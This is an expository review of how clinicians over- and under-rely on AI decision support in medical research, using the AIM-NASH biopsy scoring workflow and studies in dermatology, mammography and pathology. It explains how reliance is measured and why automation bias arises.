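# Human autonomy and over-reliance on clinical decision support in research

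## Clinical decision support, over-reliance and autonomy in research

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician or patient information or advice about a particular case, such as a diagnosis, an estimate of risk or a recommended treatment. Clinicians sometimes follow this advice when it is wrong or reject it when it is right. Either mistake can harm a patient. In a research study, it can also distort the findings, and it is harder to guard against because the software's error rate may still be unknown.

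The problem can arise in drug trials for MASH, a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and leads to inflammation and scarring. A pathologist examines a sample of each patient's liver and grades the scarring from stage 0 (none) to stage 4 (cirrhosis). The grade helps determine who can enter the trial, since most take only patients at stage 2 or above, and later whether the drug worked. Since 2025, European and US regulators have accepted the use of AIM-NASH, a program that scores scanned biopsies for the pathologist to review. If a pathologist reads a slide as stage 1 and AIM-NASH scores it as stage 2, the patient might qualify for the trial on the program's score but probably not on the pathologist's reading.

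The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes a workflow in which a one-point difference between the pathologist's score and the program's counts as agreement, so the pathologist accepts the program's score and signs out the case. Only a two-point difference sends the slide to a second pathologist. The workflow is meant to reduce inconsistency, since pathologists often grade the same biopsy differently. But in the validation study, one-point differences arose in 15 to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, while two-point differences arose in fewer than 2%.

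AIM-NASH's accuracy also depended on the disease stage. Judged against an expert panel, it correctly classified more of the patients at stage 2 or 3 than pathologists working alone did (by 9.3 percentage points), but fewer of the patients outside those stages (by 8.6 points). The agency considered it debatable whether the program's weaker results at particular stages were due to chance. The US regulator, the FDA (2025), accepted the program that December and describes pathologists as "fully responsible for final interpretation". The pathologist in the example is therefore responsible for a score he or she would not have given.

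### Forms of decision support

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) contrasts decision support with older instruments. A laboratory analyser or a heart monitor produces data that the clinician interprets. Decision support also supplies an interpretation, which enters the clinician's deliberation directly.

The simplest form of clinical decision support is an alert that follows a fixed rule, such as a warning that a new prescription interacts with a drug the patient already takes. Risk models combine many measurements into one estimate, such as the chance that a patient is developing sepsis. Image-analysis tools mark suspicious areas on a mammogram or on live colonoscopy video. One program analyses emergency calls as they happen and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. Large language models can answer a question about a case with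 a list of diagnoses or a whole treatment plan.

These forms of decision support differ in how much the clinician has to check. A pharmacist can look up the rule behind a drug alert, and a radiologist can look at the spot that an image reader has marked. A treatment plan from a language model may contain a dozen claims, each needing its own check. US law exempts some decision support from regulation as a medical device, according to the MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), a guide for research ethics committees. One condition is that clinicians can review the basis of the advice themselves and need not rely mainly on it. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for this exemption.

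### Three research settings

In some studies, the tool is the intervention being tested. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) discusses a randomised trial of the emergency-call program. On recorded calls, the program had detected cardiac arrests faster and more often than dispatchers had. In the trial, it sent live alerts, which dispatchers were free to ignore. Dispatchers who received the alerts did not identify significantly more cardiac arrests than those who did not. Such a trial measures how well the program and its user perform together, which can differ considerably from the program's accuracy alone.

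In other studies, the tool guides decisions in a trial of something else, as AIM-NASH does in trials of MASH drugs. The MRCT Center lists other such uses: choosing participants, deciding on treatment, monitoring patients and detecting side effects. In these trials, a software error can be mistaken for a fact about the patient or the drug, and the trial's reviewers may be focused on the drug.

Researchers also study clinicians in simulations. For *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), 70 US physicians consented to work through written cases with a language model. The researchers randomly assigned them to consult the model first or to use it for a second opinion. Because no patient depends on the answers, a simulation can include seeded errors, which researchers deliberately put into the advice. But physicians who know that the patient is fictional may check the advice more or less carefully than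 they would on a busy ward.

The settings can overlap. Patients' survival was at stake in the emergency-call trial, but the dispatchers' behaviour largely determined the result, and in that sense the dispatchers were also subjects of the trial.

### The clinician's autonomy and the participant's

The MRCT Center asks ethics committees to protect the autonomy of patients, researchers and clinicians, and names over-reliance, loss of skill and deference to AI as dangers. But a clinician's autonomy is different from a research participant's.

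For the clinician, autonomy means forming an independent judgement and being able to act on it. A clinician may agree with a tool with or without having formed such a judgement. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a study of clinicians using AI in complex treatment decisions, distinguishes two kinds of agreement, which it calls confirmation and acceptance. In confirmation, the clinician already has a plan and finds that the AI's information supports it. In acceptance, which was rarer, the clinician has no plan yet and adopts the AI's. The two may look the same in the chart, but only in confirmation did the clinician make an assessment that could be compared with the AI's.

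Participants exercise autonomy by making informed and voluntary choices about whether to join a study, whether to stay in it, and which treatment to accept. Most cannot check a diagnosis themselves, so they depend on a clinician to explain the options and how those options fit their circumstances. If the clinician loses autonomy by over-relying on decision support, this can undermine the participant's autonomy too.

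In cancer care, specialists meet as tumour boards to agree on a patient's treatment. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a 2026 review, describes boards that overruled AI advice that followed the guidelines because of other illnesses, side effects from earlier treatment, or the patient's own preferences. The AI had not received data on any of these. If a board had deferred to the AI, its decision would have left out the patient's preferences without anyone choosing to ignore them. The patient might still have agreed to the plan, believing that the doctors had considered those preferences.

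Something similar can happen in the MASH trial. The participant hears that the biopsy shows stage 2 scarring and weighs the risks of an experimental drug against a disease of that severity. If the pathologist saw stage 1, the participant is deciding without information that a reasonable person might want. Hildt adds that a clinician who cannot tell how the software reached its output can only choose whether to rely on it, and can explain little to a participant who asks for the reasons.

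A clinician who follows a tool because there is good evidence that it is more accurate is exercising judgement, so how often clinicians disagree with the software is a poor measure of their autonomy. In the AIM-NASH validation, pathologists who used the program came closer to the expert panel on inflammation and on swollen liver cells than pathologists who worked without it. A participant whose pathologist refused such help on principle would, on average, be making choices with worse information. Hildt also notes several authors who doubt that autonomy requires an explanation of how the software works.

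### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

Reliance is the behaviour of following or rejecting advice. It differs from trust, which is an attitude that people report. Over-reliance means following wrong advice when one would have been right without it or after ordinary checking. Under-reliance means rejecting right advice when one's own judgement is wrong. A clinician who would have made the same mistake without the tool has not over-relied on it, so counting all errors made with a tool overstates over-reliance.

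In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, an October 2026 study, clinicians diagnosed images of the middle ear, saw an AI recommendation and then gave a final diagnosis. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the recommendation in 395 of these, and were right to do so in 379. They rejected it in the other 104 and ended with a wrong diagnosis in 71, though the AI may also have been wrong in some of those. After seeing the AI's output, clinicians also changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of these the AI had agreed with the correct first diagnosis, so at most 13 can be cases of over-reliance, in which a clinician gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one.

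Under-reliance was probably the more serious failure in that study, partly because the tool was accurate and gave clinicians few wrong recommendations to follow. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a 2025 study of Barrett's oesophagus (a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer), examiners also disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. The dispatchers who did little with their cardiac arrest alerts may have under-relied on them too, although nobody has studied their reasons, and frequent false alarms would have given them grounds for caution.

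Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output and discount evidence that contradicts it, is one cause of over-reliance. It can lead to errors of commission and omission. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when a pathologist correctly sees stage 1 but defers to the program and records its mistaken stage 2. An omission error is missing something because the tool did not flag it. For example, AIM-NASH scores only four features of MASH, so the pathologist has to look for any other disease in the sample. A pathologist who checks the four scores and finds them reasonable, but overlooks signs of a second disease, has made an omission error. Omission errors are harder to notice because there is no recommendation to disagree with.

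The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) defines a related term, automation complacency, as poor monitoring of automated systems, especially very reliable ones. When software rarely makes mistakes, the people checking it may become less watchful and miss the few it makes.

### History of the concept

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier, at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, at the University of Illinois, studied how pilots used automated aids. *Automation Bias*, which they wrote with colleagues, described the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking" and divided the resulting mistakes into omission and commission errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) recounts a simulator study in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although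 the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators of fire. The pilots said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In medicine, *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt published a systematic review of the evidence on clinical decision support in 2012, and *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, by Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), studied the problem in prescribing software.

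### What is different about research

Clinicians need to know how good a tool is to rely on it appropriately, but studies are often done to find this out. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* (2026) evaluated a language model that health workers in Kenya used in the care of 550 newborns. Independent experts judged 75% of its recommendations correct, 15% partially correct, and about 10% neither. The health workers did not have these figures when they began. Some tools also keep learning from new data during a study, so what clinicians learn early on about when to doubt them may no longer hold later.

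The study protocol may also limit what a clinician can do with the advice. The physicians in *From Tool to Teammate* had to consult the model at a set point, and six of the 70 did not follow the procedure for every case. The AIM-NASH workflow is more restrictive because it requires the pathologist to treat a one-point disagreement as agreement. A pathologist who is alert and believes the program is wrong may therefore still have to sign out its score. This deference comes from the protocol rather than automation bias, so training the pathologist to be more sceptical would not change it.

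Deference can also affect the result of a trial, and the AIM-NASH validation shows how. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. On a set of 74 slides, agreement about scarring between pairs of pathologists ranged from 0.906 to 1 with the program and from 0.091 to 0.735 without it. In the main validation study, however, agreement with the expert panel was 0.653 with the program and 0.645 without. On scarring, then, the program made pathologists much more consistent with one another but hardly any more accurate. Pathologists who all accept the program's scores share its mistakes, so those mistakes don't cancel out as some do when pathologists read independently.

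How much this matters depends on which patients the mistakes affect. If they are equally common in the drug and placebo groups, they will usually make the difference between the groups harder to see. If the drug alters the tissue in a way that the program misreads, they could create an apparent benefit or hide a real one. The European Medicines Agency advises drug developers to test whether the drug's effect looks different with the program's scores than with human readings. But it recommends this for the slides that pathologists reject, of which there have been very few so far. The test would miss the far more frequent one-point disagreements.

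The choice of reader can decide whether a trial appears to succeed. When researchers rescored a completed trial of the drug pegbelfermin with AIM-NASH alone, they found a statistically significant difference between drug and placebo, whereas the original pathologist's readings had shown an effect that was not significant. The agency took this and similar reanalyses as a sign that the program makes results clearer without biasing them. That may be right, since more consistent scoring makes a real effect easier to detect. But a consistent error that favoured the drug would produce the same pattern, and comparing the two sets of scores cannot distinguish between these explanations.

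## How reliance on advice is measured

If a dermatologist and a tool both judge a mole benign, the dermatologist may have followed the tool or reached the same answer alone. Agreement is therefore poor evidence of reliance. Two competent diagnosticians working independently will agree on most cases because both are usually right.

Agreement with advice can be a misleading measure of reliance, because a clinician may have reached the same answer before seeing the advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists judged 24 images of skin lesions, first alone and then with AI advice, which the researchers had made wrong for five of the images. In 67% of the 5,352 decisions, the final answer and the advice were either both right or both wrong. But in 94% of those decisions,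 the dermatologist's first answer had already matched the advice in this way. Dermatologists changed their answer to match the advice in only 221 decisions, about 4% of the total.

### First answer, advice, final answer

Researchers can ask clinicians for an answer before showing them the advice, to distinguish those who follow it from those who had already reached the same answer. Psychologists call this the judge-advisor system. The judge, here the clinician, gives a first answer, sees the advisor's recommendation and then gives a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance on AI, 20 of which used a procedure of this kind.

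The clinician's first answer and the tool's advice can each be right or wrong, which makes four combinations. The dermatologists' decisions divide among them as follows:

| First answer | Advice | Decisions | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,853 | 2,847 right, 6 wrong |
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 right, 1,245 wrong |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 487 right, 82 wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 3 right, 543 wrong |

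Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that only disagreements reveal reliance. When the advice repeats the clinician's own answer and the clinician keeps it, nobody can tell which of the two the clinician relied on. That leaves the cases in which only one of them was right, and these give two rates:

Over-reliance rate = switches to wrong advice ÷ cases where only the clinician was right

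Under-reliance rate = refusals to switch to right advice ÷ cases where only the tool was right

For the dermatologists, the over-reliance rate was 14% (82 of 569) and the under-reliance rate was 90% (1,245 of 1,384). They seldom switched from a right answer to a wrong one, but they also seldom let the AI correct their mistakes. The under-reliance rate may be somewhat inflated, because the dermatologists answered on a sliding scale from benign to malignant and the researchers counted positions near the middle as wrong, even though some of these answers expressed doubt.

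Both rates leave out cases where the clinician and the tool are both wrong. A clinician who is unsure of a wrong diagnosis may stop checking it once the tool gives the same one. This is over-reliance if ordinary checking would have exposed the error, but the procedure cannot detect it because the clinician's answer never changes. Finding such cases would require a comparison group of clinicians who review the case a second time without advice.

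### Competing definitions

Researchers have not settled on one definition of over-reliance. In 10 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the researchers counted any wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person had been wrong from the start. The review's own appendix gives yet another formula, which divides by all initial disagreements. The choice makes a great difference to the dermatologists' results:

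| Definition | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases where only the clinician (or only the tool) was right | 14% | 90% |
| Share of all wrong (or right) advice | 56% | 30% |
| Share of all initial disagreements | 4% | 64% |

The second definition makes over-reliance look like the dermatologists' main problem because it includes decisions in which they were wrong before they saw any advice. These made up 543 of the 625 decisions behind the 56%. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, avoids this by counting "negative consultations", in which wrong advice overturns a correct first answer. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt had proposed that measure in their 2012 review. A reader comparing over-reliance rates from two studies needs to check the denominator of each rate.

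### From reliance to accuracy

The switching rates determine how much a tool changes the accuracy of the person using it:

Team accuracy = unaided accuracy + (share of cases where only the tool is right × rate of switching to it) − (share where only the clinician is right × rate of switching away)

Suppose a clinician assesses 200 cases and is right in 160, while the tool is right in 180. If their errors are independent, the tool is right in 36 (90%) of the 40 cases the clinician gets wrong, and both are wrong in the other 4. The tool is wrong in 16 (10%) of the 160 cases the clinician gets right.

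- A clinician who switches in half of all disagreements gains 18 right answers and loses 8, for a total of 170.
- A clinician who always follows the tool gains 36 and loses 16, for a total of 180.
- A clinician who switches in 27 of the 36 cases and 4 of the 16 reaches 183.

The clinician who switches half the time could be choosing at random and still gets ten more cases right than without the tool, so better accuracy doesn't prove that a clinician can tell good advice from bad. The clinician who always follows the tool has an over-reliance rate of 100% and does better still, because the tool is more accurate than the clinician alone. A clinician adds to the tool's accuracy only when the mistakes they catch outnumber the right answers they reject. Only the clinician who discriminates does this, catching 12 of the tool's mistakes and rejecting 9 of its right answers.

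The formula assumes that the final answer is right whenever the clinician's first answer and the tool's advice are both right, and wrong whenever both are wrong. This is reasonable for a yes-or-no diagnosis, because an exception would require the clinician to abandon an answer that the tool had just confirmed. For the dermatologists, the formula predicts 3,479 right final answers, and they gave 3,476. The assumption is less safe when there are many possible diagnoses, because the clinician and the tool may give different wrong answers, and the disagreement may prompt the clinician to think again and find the right one.

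The example assumes that errors are independent, but real errors often overlap because some cases are hard for everyone. The dermatologists' first answers were right for 67% of the images with right advice but only 51% of those with wrong advice, even though the researchers had chosen at random which images would get wrong advice. Such overlap leaves fewer cases in which either party can correct the other.

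Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, conclude that researchers should report accuracy and reliance together, because a change to a tool's design can raise accuracy simply by making people follow it more often. Something similar happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment that added written explanations to AI advice. The explanations raised a combined score for following right advice and rejecting wrong advice by 2 to 4 percentage points. But people became no better at rejecting wrong advice. They did so in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

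Perfect discrimination would give 196 right answers in the example, but the clinician may lack the information to achieve it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore proposes a more realistic benchmark, the best result anyone could get by combining the person's prediction with the AI's. A clinician who reaches this benchmark has made full use of both predictions, even with fewer than 196 right answers.

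### Weight of advice

Switching rates suit diagnoses but not doses or probabilities, where a clinician can move part of the way towards the advice. For these, researchers use the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If a physician plans to give 200 ml of fluid an hour, the tool recommends 400 and the physician settles on 250, the weight of advice is 50 ÷ 200, or 0.25. A value of 0 means that the physician ignored the advice, and 1 means full adoption. A negative value means that the physician moved away from it. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down, which would give 4 here.)

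The measure becomes unstable when the first answer is close to the advice, because even a small change then produces a large ratio. It is undefined when the two are identical. Küper and colleagues capped it at −1 and 1, assuming that 100% is the largest possible shift. The cap also limits the effect of extreme ratios.

Weight of advice also does not reflect whether the advice was right, so researchers have to calculate it separately for right and wrong advice. The dermatologists moved about a tenth of the way towards the advice in both cases, and only slightly further when it was right. A low weight does not guarantee safety either, because a physician who moves a quarter of the way towards a tenfold overdose still prescribes more than three times the intended dose.

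### Stated trust and behaviour

Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people who give an answer before they see the advice may cling to it, which would make them look less reliant than they would be in practice. This method also differs from many real workflows, which show the advice from the start. To avoid these problems, researchers sometimes ask people how much they trust the tool. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found 57 healthcare studies that measured trust. Of these, 41 used self-reports, 17 observed behaviour, and only six checked whether trust matched the AI's performance.

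In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) measured both trust and behaviour in 59 nurses and nine physicians from a paid online panel. Each participant read 21 short fictional cases, accepted or rejected an AI recommendation for each, and rated the recommendation from 1 to 7 for trust, transparency and likelihood of acting on it. Eleven of the 21 recommendations were deliberately wrong. After each case, participants learned whether the recommendation had been right.

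Participants rated wrong recommendations an average of 0.77 points lower than right ones, after adjustment for other factors. They still accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748). In one of the two sets of cases, average trust fell from 5.4 to 3.6 when the first wrong recommendation appeared, but 16 of 34 participants accepted it.

The gap between trust and behaviour may be smaller than this suggests. Trust in wrong advice was lower, but a typical participant still rated it close to 4, the midpoint of the scale. Undecided people who have to accept or reject a recommendation might well accept it half the time. Group averages also cannot show that the people who doubted a recommendation were the ones who accepted it.

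The 50% is not comparable with the dermatologists' 14% either, because the participants gave no first answer. Some of them might have made the same mistakes without advice, especially as nurses don't usually make primary care diagnoses. A closer comparison is with the dermatologists' final answers, which were wrong in 56% of the cases where the advice was wrong. Even so, a study that asked only about trust would have recorded a healthy drop in trust when the advice was wrong and missed how often participants accepted it.

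Other experiments have found that trust predicts behaviour only loosely. Among the dermatologists, trust explained 5.8% of the variation in weight of advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between how much people said they relied on an AI and how much they followed its recommendations was 0.425, which corresponds to about 18% of the variation. The connection can be loose because a clinician may distrust a tool but have no time to check it, or may trust it in general and still spot a particular mistake. Questionnaires can show whether clinicians like a tool and are willing to use it, but they are weak evidence of what clinicians do when it is wrong.

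### Override logs, response times and eye tracking

Hospital software can log whether clinicians accept or override each recommendation. These logs cover real patients and require no extra work from clinicians, but they usually don't include the clinician's judgment before seeing the recommendation or the correct answer. It is therefore often unclear whether an override corrected an error or introduced one, or whether a clinician who accepted a recommendation had independently agreed with it. The protocol can also hide disagreement. For example, a log of final AIM-NASH scores would show no override where the pathologist had differed by one point.

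Researchers can learn more from a log if experts review a sample of the cases and decide which recommendations were wrong. The sample has to include accepted recommendations, because over-reliance occurs when clinicians accept wrong ones, and a review of overrides alone would miss it.

Response times limit how much checking a clinician can have done, since nobody can verify a long treatment plan in two seconds. But a clinician who accepts a single score in two seconds may already have reached the same score, and one who takes two minutes may be checking, confused or interrupted. Missing answers under a time limit are just as ambiguous. Half of the participants in the nurse-dominant pilot had 45 seconds for each case, and Choudhury and colleagues counted their 50 missing answers as rejections, which raised the rejection rate for correct advice from 13.2% to 16.5%.

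In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) used eye-tracking glasses to record where 19 intensive-care physicians looked in a simulated ward. The physicians chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw a safe or unsafe AI recommendation, and could then revise their doses. They fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. This suggests that they noticed something unusual about the unsafe advice, which a log of overrides would not show.

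But the number of fixations did not correlate with the weight the physicians gave to the advice, or with how useful they said the AI's explanations were. The study had only 19 physicians, so it could easily have missed a real connection. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, another simulation study, also found that unsafe advice attracted more attention, although physicians did not stop all of it.

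### Whether reliance measures miss usefulness

A clinician can rely on a tool appropriately and still get little from it. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that researchers have paid too much attention to trust, reliance and accuracy on the AI's own task, and too little to whether the tool helps clinicians. Clinicians often adopt part of a recommendation, which a measure that records only acceptance or rejection cannot capture. Advice that clinicians follow in an experiment may be unnecessary on a ward if it arrives after they have placed the order. A wrong diagnosis from the AI might still prompt a test or an early follow-up that benefits the patient. Clinicians may also find uses the designers did not plan, such as showing an AI's explanation to a patient or colleague.

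The objection is right that reliance measures are incomplete. In the worked example, a clinician who never switches has an over-reliance rate of zero but gains nothing from the tool. The under-reliance rate would show that failure, but neither rate measures time saved or whether the conversation with the patient was clearer. The experiments also often differ greatly from clinical work. In 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the people receiving advice were novices.

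However, measuring a tool's usefulness cannot replace measuring reliance, because a tool can save a clinician time and still lead to wrong diagnoses that the clinician may never discover. *Over-Relying on Reliance* is a position paper without a new experiment. It suggests that wrong advice can lead to helpful tests, but this needs evidence because wrong advice can also lead to harmful tests. Partial acceptance is easier to address. Weight of advice already captures it for doses, and researchers can score a treatment plan one element at a time. Sivaraman and colleagues also want to keep reliance measures, but they recommend more realistic experiments, such as letting radiologists write a free-text diagnosis as they would for a real patient.

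How much the objection matters depends on the tool. AIM-NASH and the pathologist do the same task, and the trial uses the score directly, so switching rates capture most of what matters. A language model's treatment plan is harder to assess because several plans may be acceptable. Researchers could put a deliberate error into the plan, such as a drug the patient is allergic to, and count how often it remains in the clinician's final orders. They would still need a separate measure of whether the rest of the plan improved the patient's care.

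## What a wrong recommendation does to a clinician's decision

Suppose a mammogram shows a small tumour, but a program suggests that it shows nothing suspicious, and the radiologist agrees. Psychologists would explain the mistake as a series of steps. The program's suggestion, which often arrives before the radiologist has formed a view, becomes the first hypothesis. This is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or answer one receives, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. The radiologist then looks mainly for signs that fit the suggestion and stops looking for contrary signs too soon. Checks that could have exposed the mistake, such as enlarging a doubtful area, no longer seem worth the time, and the radiologist accepts the suggestion and signs the report.

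Researchers can choose what advice clinicians see and record what they decide, so they have direct evidence of both. They know less about how the advice affects the decision. Some experiments have measured how far advice shifts an estimate, and others have tracked radiologists' eyes as they search an image. The idea that clinicians skip checks is mostly inferred from their mistakes.

### Accepting wrong advice

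In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI system, but the researchers had only simulated one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

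The researchers divided the radiologists by experience. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the size of each group, and AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) gives the average years of experience.

| Group | Average experience | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
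| Inexperienced (11) | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were right. Experience made a clear difference only when the suggestions were wrong, and even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of those ratings wrong. The inexperienced group was significantly more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that made the image look more suspicious than it was. Such a mistake is more likely to lead to unnecessary tests than to a missed cancer.

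The gap of 60 percentage points in the inexperienced group probably overstates the harm. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers did not compare these results with those of radiologists reading without AI. Correct suggestions presumably helped, so these radiologists might have scored below 80% on their own. But even inexperienced radiologists are very unlikely to rate only a fifth of mammograms correctly unaided.

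Sánchez points out that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. In a clinic, radiologists might be less prepared for a mistake because the system rarely made one, but they might also take more care over a real patient. The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions can lead radiologists into mistakes, but it doesn't show how often this happens in a clinic.

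### Anchoring on the advice

*Stuck on Suggestions* measured anchoring in pathology and tried to distinguish it from automation bias. Twenty-eight pathology experts, about half of them with more than 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again, this time with an estimate from a working AI program on the screen. About half of the program's estimates were highly accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors.

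Pathologists use these estimates to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. The threshold for one common method is 25%, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the correct side of 25%. They measured automation bias by how often wrong AI advice led an expert to abandon a correct first answer, which happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. In another 29, the AI's advice led an expert to change a wrong answer to a correct one.

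The 7% is a share of all assessments, so the over-reliance rate must be higher. Average accuracy can also hide a problem. The experts' estimates were on average about 12 percentage points from the reference value with the AI, compared with about 14 without it. But among the experts who crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI, more moved to the wrong side than to the right one.

To measure anchoring, the researchers modelled each final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's first estimate and the AI's. The expert's estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's 0.44. An expert who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would therefore end up near 29%. If the sample really contained 22% tumour cells, the expert would have moved from the correct side of the threshold to the wrong one without fully accepting the AI's figure.

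This example also shows why the study does not really separate the two biases. The same movement towards the AI counts as anchoring on the percentage scale, and also as automation bias if it crosses the line in the wrong direction. The researchers regard anchoring as a facet of automation bias and use a single measure of reliance for both when they study the effects of experience and confidence.

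A weight of 0.44 does not prove that the experts were biased. Averaging two independent estimates usually gives a better result than using either alone, so giving the AI nearly half the weight could be sensible. The experts gave the AI's estimate less weight when it was further from the reference value than their own, but they still moved toward it. This is a drawback of the advice, though the experts had no certain way of knowing which estimate was worse.

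The study would have been stronger with a second reading without AI. Experts don't always give the same estimate twice, and a second look may bring them closer to the truth. Because the AI's estimates also tend to follow the truth, the model could attribute some of that movement to the AI even if the experts had ignored it. Some of the 38 harmful changes may also be ordinary variation between readings.

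AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan tried to distinguish the biases by changing when the advice appeared. They had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms and altered 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. The radiologists followed the altered rating in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) when they saw it first, and wrongly revised their answer towards it in 61 of 180 (33.9%) when they saw it after reading the mammogram.

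The researchers called the first result automation bias and the second anchoring. But a radiologist who reads the image first already has an answer, and anchoring in the strict sense would make them less likely to change it. The similar rates suggest that advice can mislead clinicians even after they have formed their own hypothesis. Anchoring on the advice is therefore less convincing as an explanation for all such mistakes, although six radiologists are too few to be sure.

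### Time pressure

The pathology experts had ten seconds per image for half of their estimates, with a countdown on the screen. Under this time pressure, the weight of the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight of the expert's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. A variant of the weight of advice also rose, from 0.48 to 0.54, a difference unlikely to arise by chance.

However, the experts made harmful switches in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. In these cases, their final estimates were an average of 27.8 percentage points from the reference value under time pressure, compared with 19.4 points without it. The researchers concluded that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent.

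The evidence for greater severity is weak. With only 19 cases in each condition and errors that varied widely, a difference of eight points could easily be due to chance. The sample was also too small to rule out an effect on frequency. The increase in reliance is better supported, but a ten-second countdown may not affect experts the way a backlog of slides at the end of a day does.

More experienced experts relied less on the AI. So did experts who had been more confident in their unaided estimates, though this link was weak. Experts who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. The AI's advice may have made them confident enough to follow it, or they may have felt more confident because they agreed with it. Either way, a clinician's confidence in an answer is poor evidence that they have checked it.

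### Searching and checking

Eye tracking can show more directly whether advice changes how a clinician looks for evidence. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten readers from England's national breast screening programme as they read 60 mammograms, first without AI and again six weeks later with AI marking suspicious areas. In 14 cases the AI missed a cancer. The median share of these cancers that readers caught fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

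These were omission errors, in which the readers seem to have taken the lack of a mark as a sign that the breast was healthy. They also fixated less often on these images, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47 without AI. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' explanation that "reduced search effort and fewer pauses" left tumours undetected. The readers' eye movements did not change when the AI was right.

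A drop of about 6% in fixation rate seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the cancers that readers had caught. A lower rate also doesn't show that they stopped searching sooner. Some may have looked straight at a tumour and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to report whether each reader's gaze landed on the tumour and for how long.

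The order of the rounds creates another difficulty. The readers worked without AI first, and they may have become less willing to call women back in the second round. That would have led them to miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms, which is what happened. In 14 other cases, where the AI had marked a healthy breast as suspicious, the readers correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without it. The changes in eye movements are some evidence that the AI itself had an effect, but having half of the readers start with AI would have helped separate that effect from the order of the rounds.

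A narrower search can also be useful. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists using AI spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. The researchers called this a more efficient search. But it can do harm when the AI misses a tumour, because radiologists spend less time looking outside the areas it directs them to.

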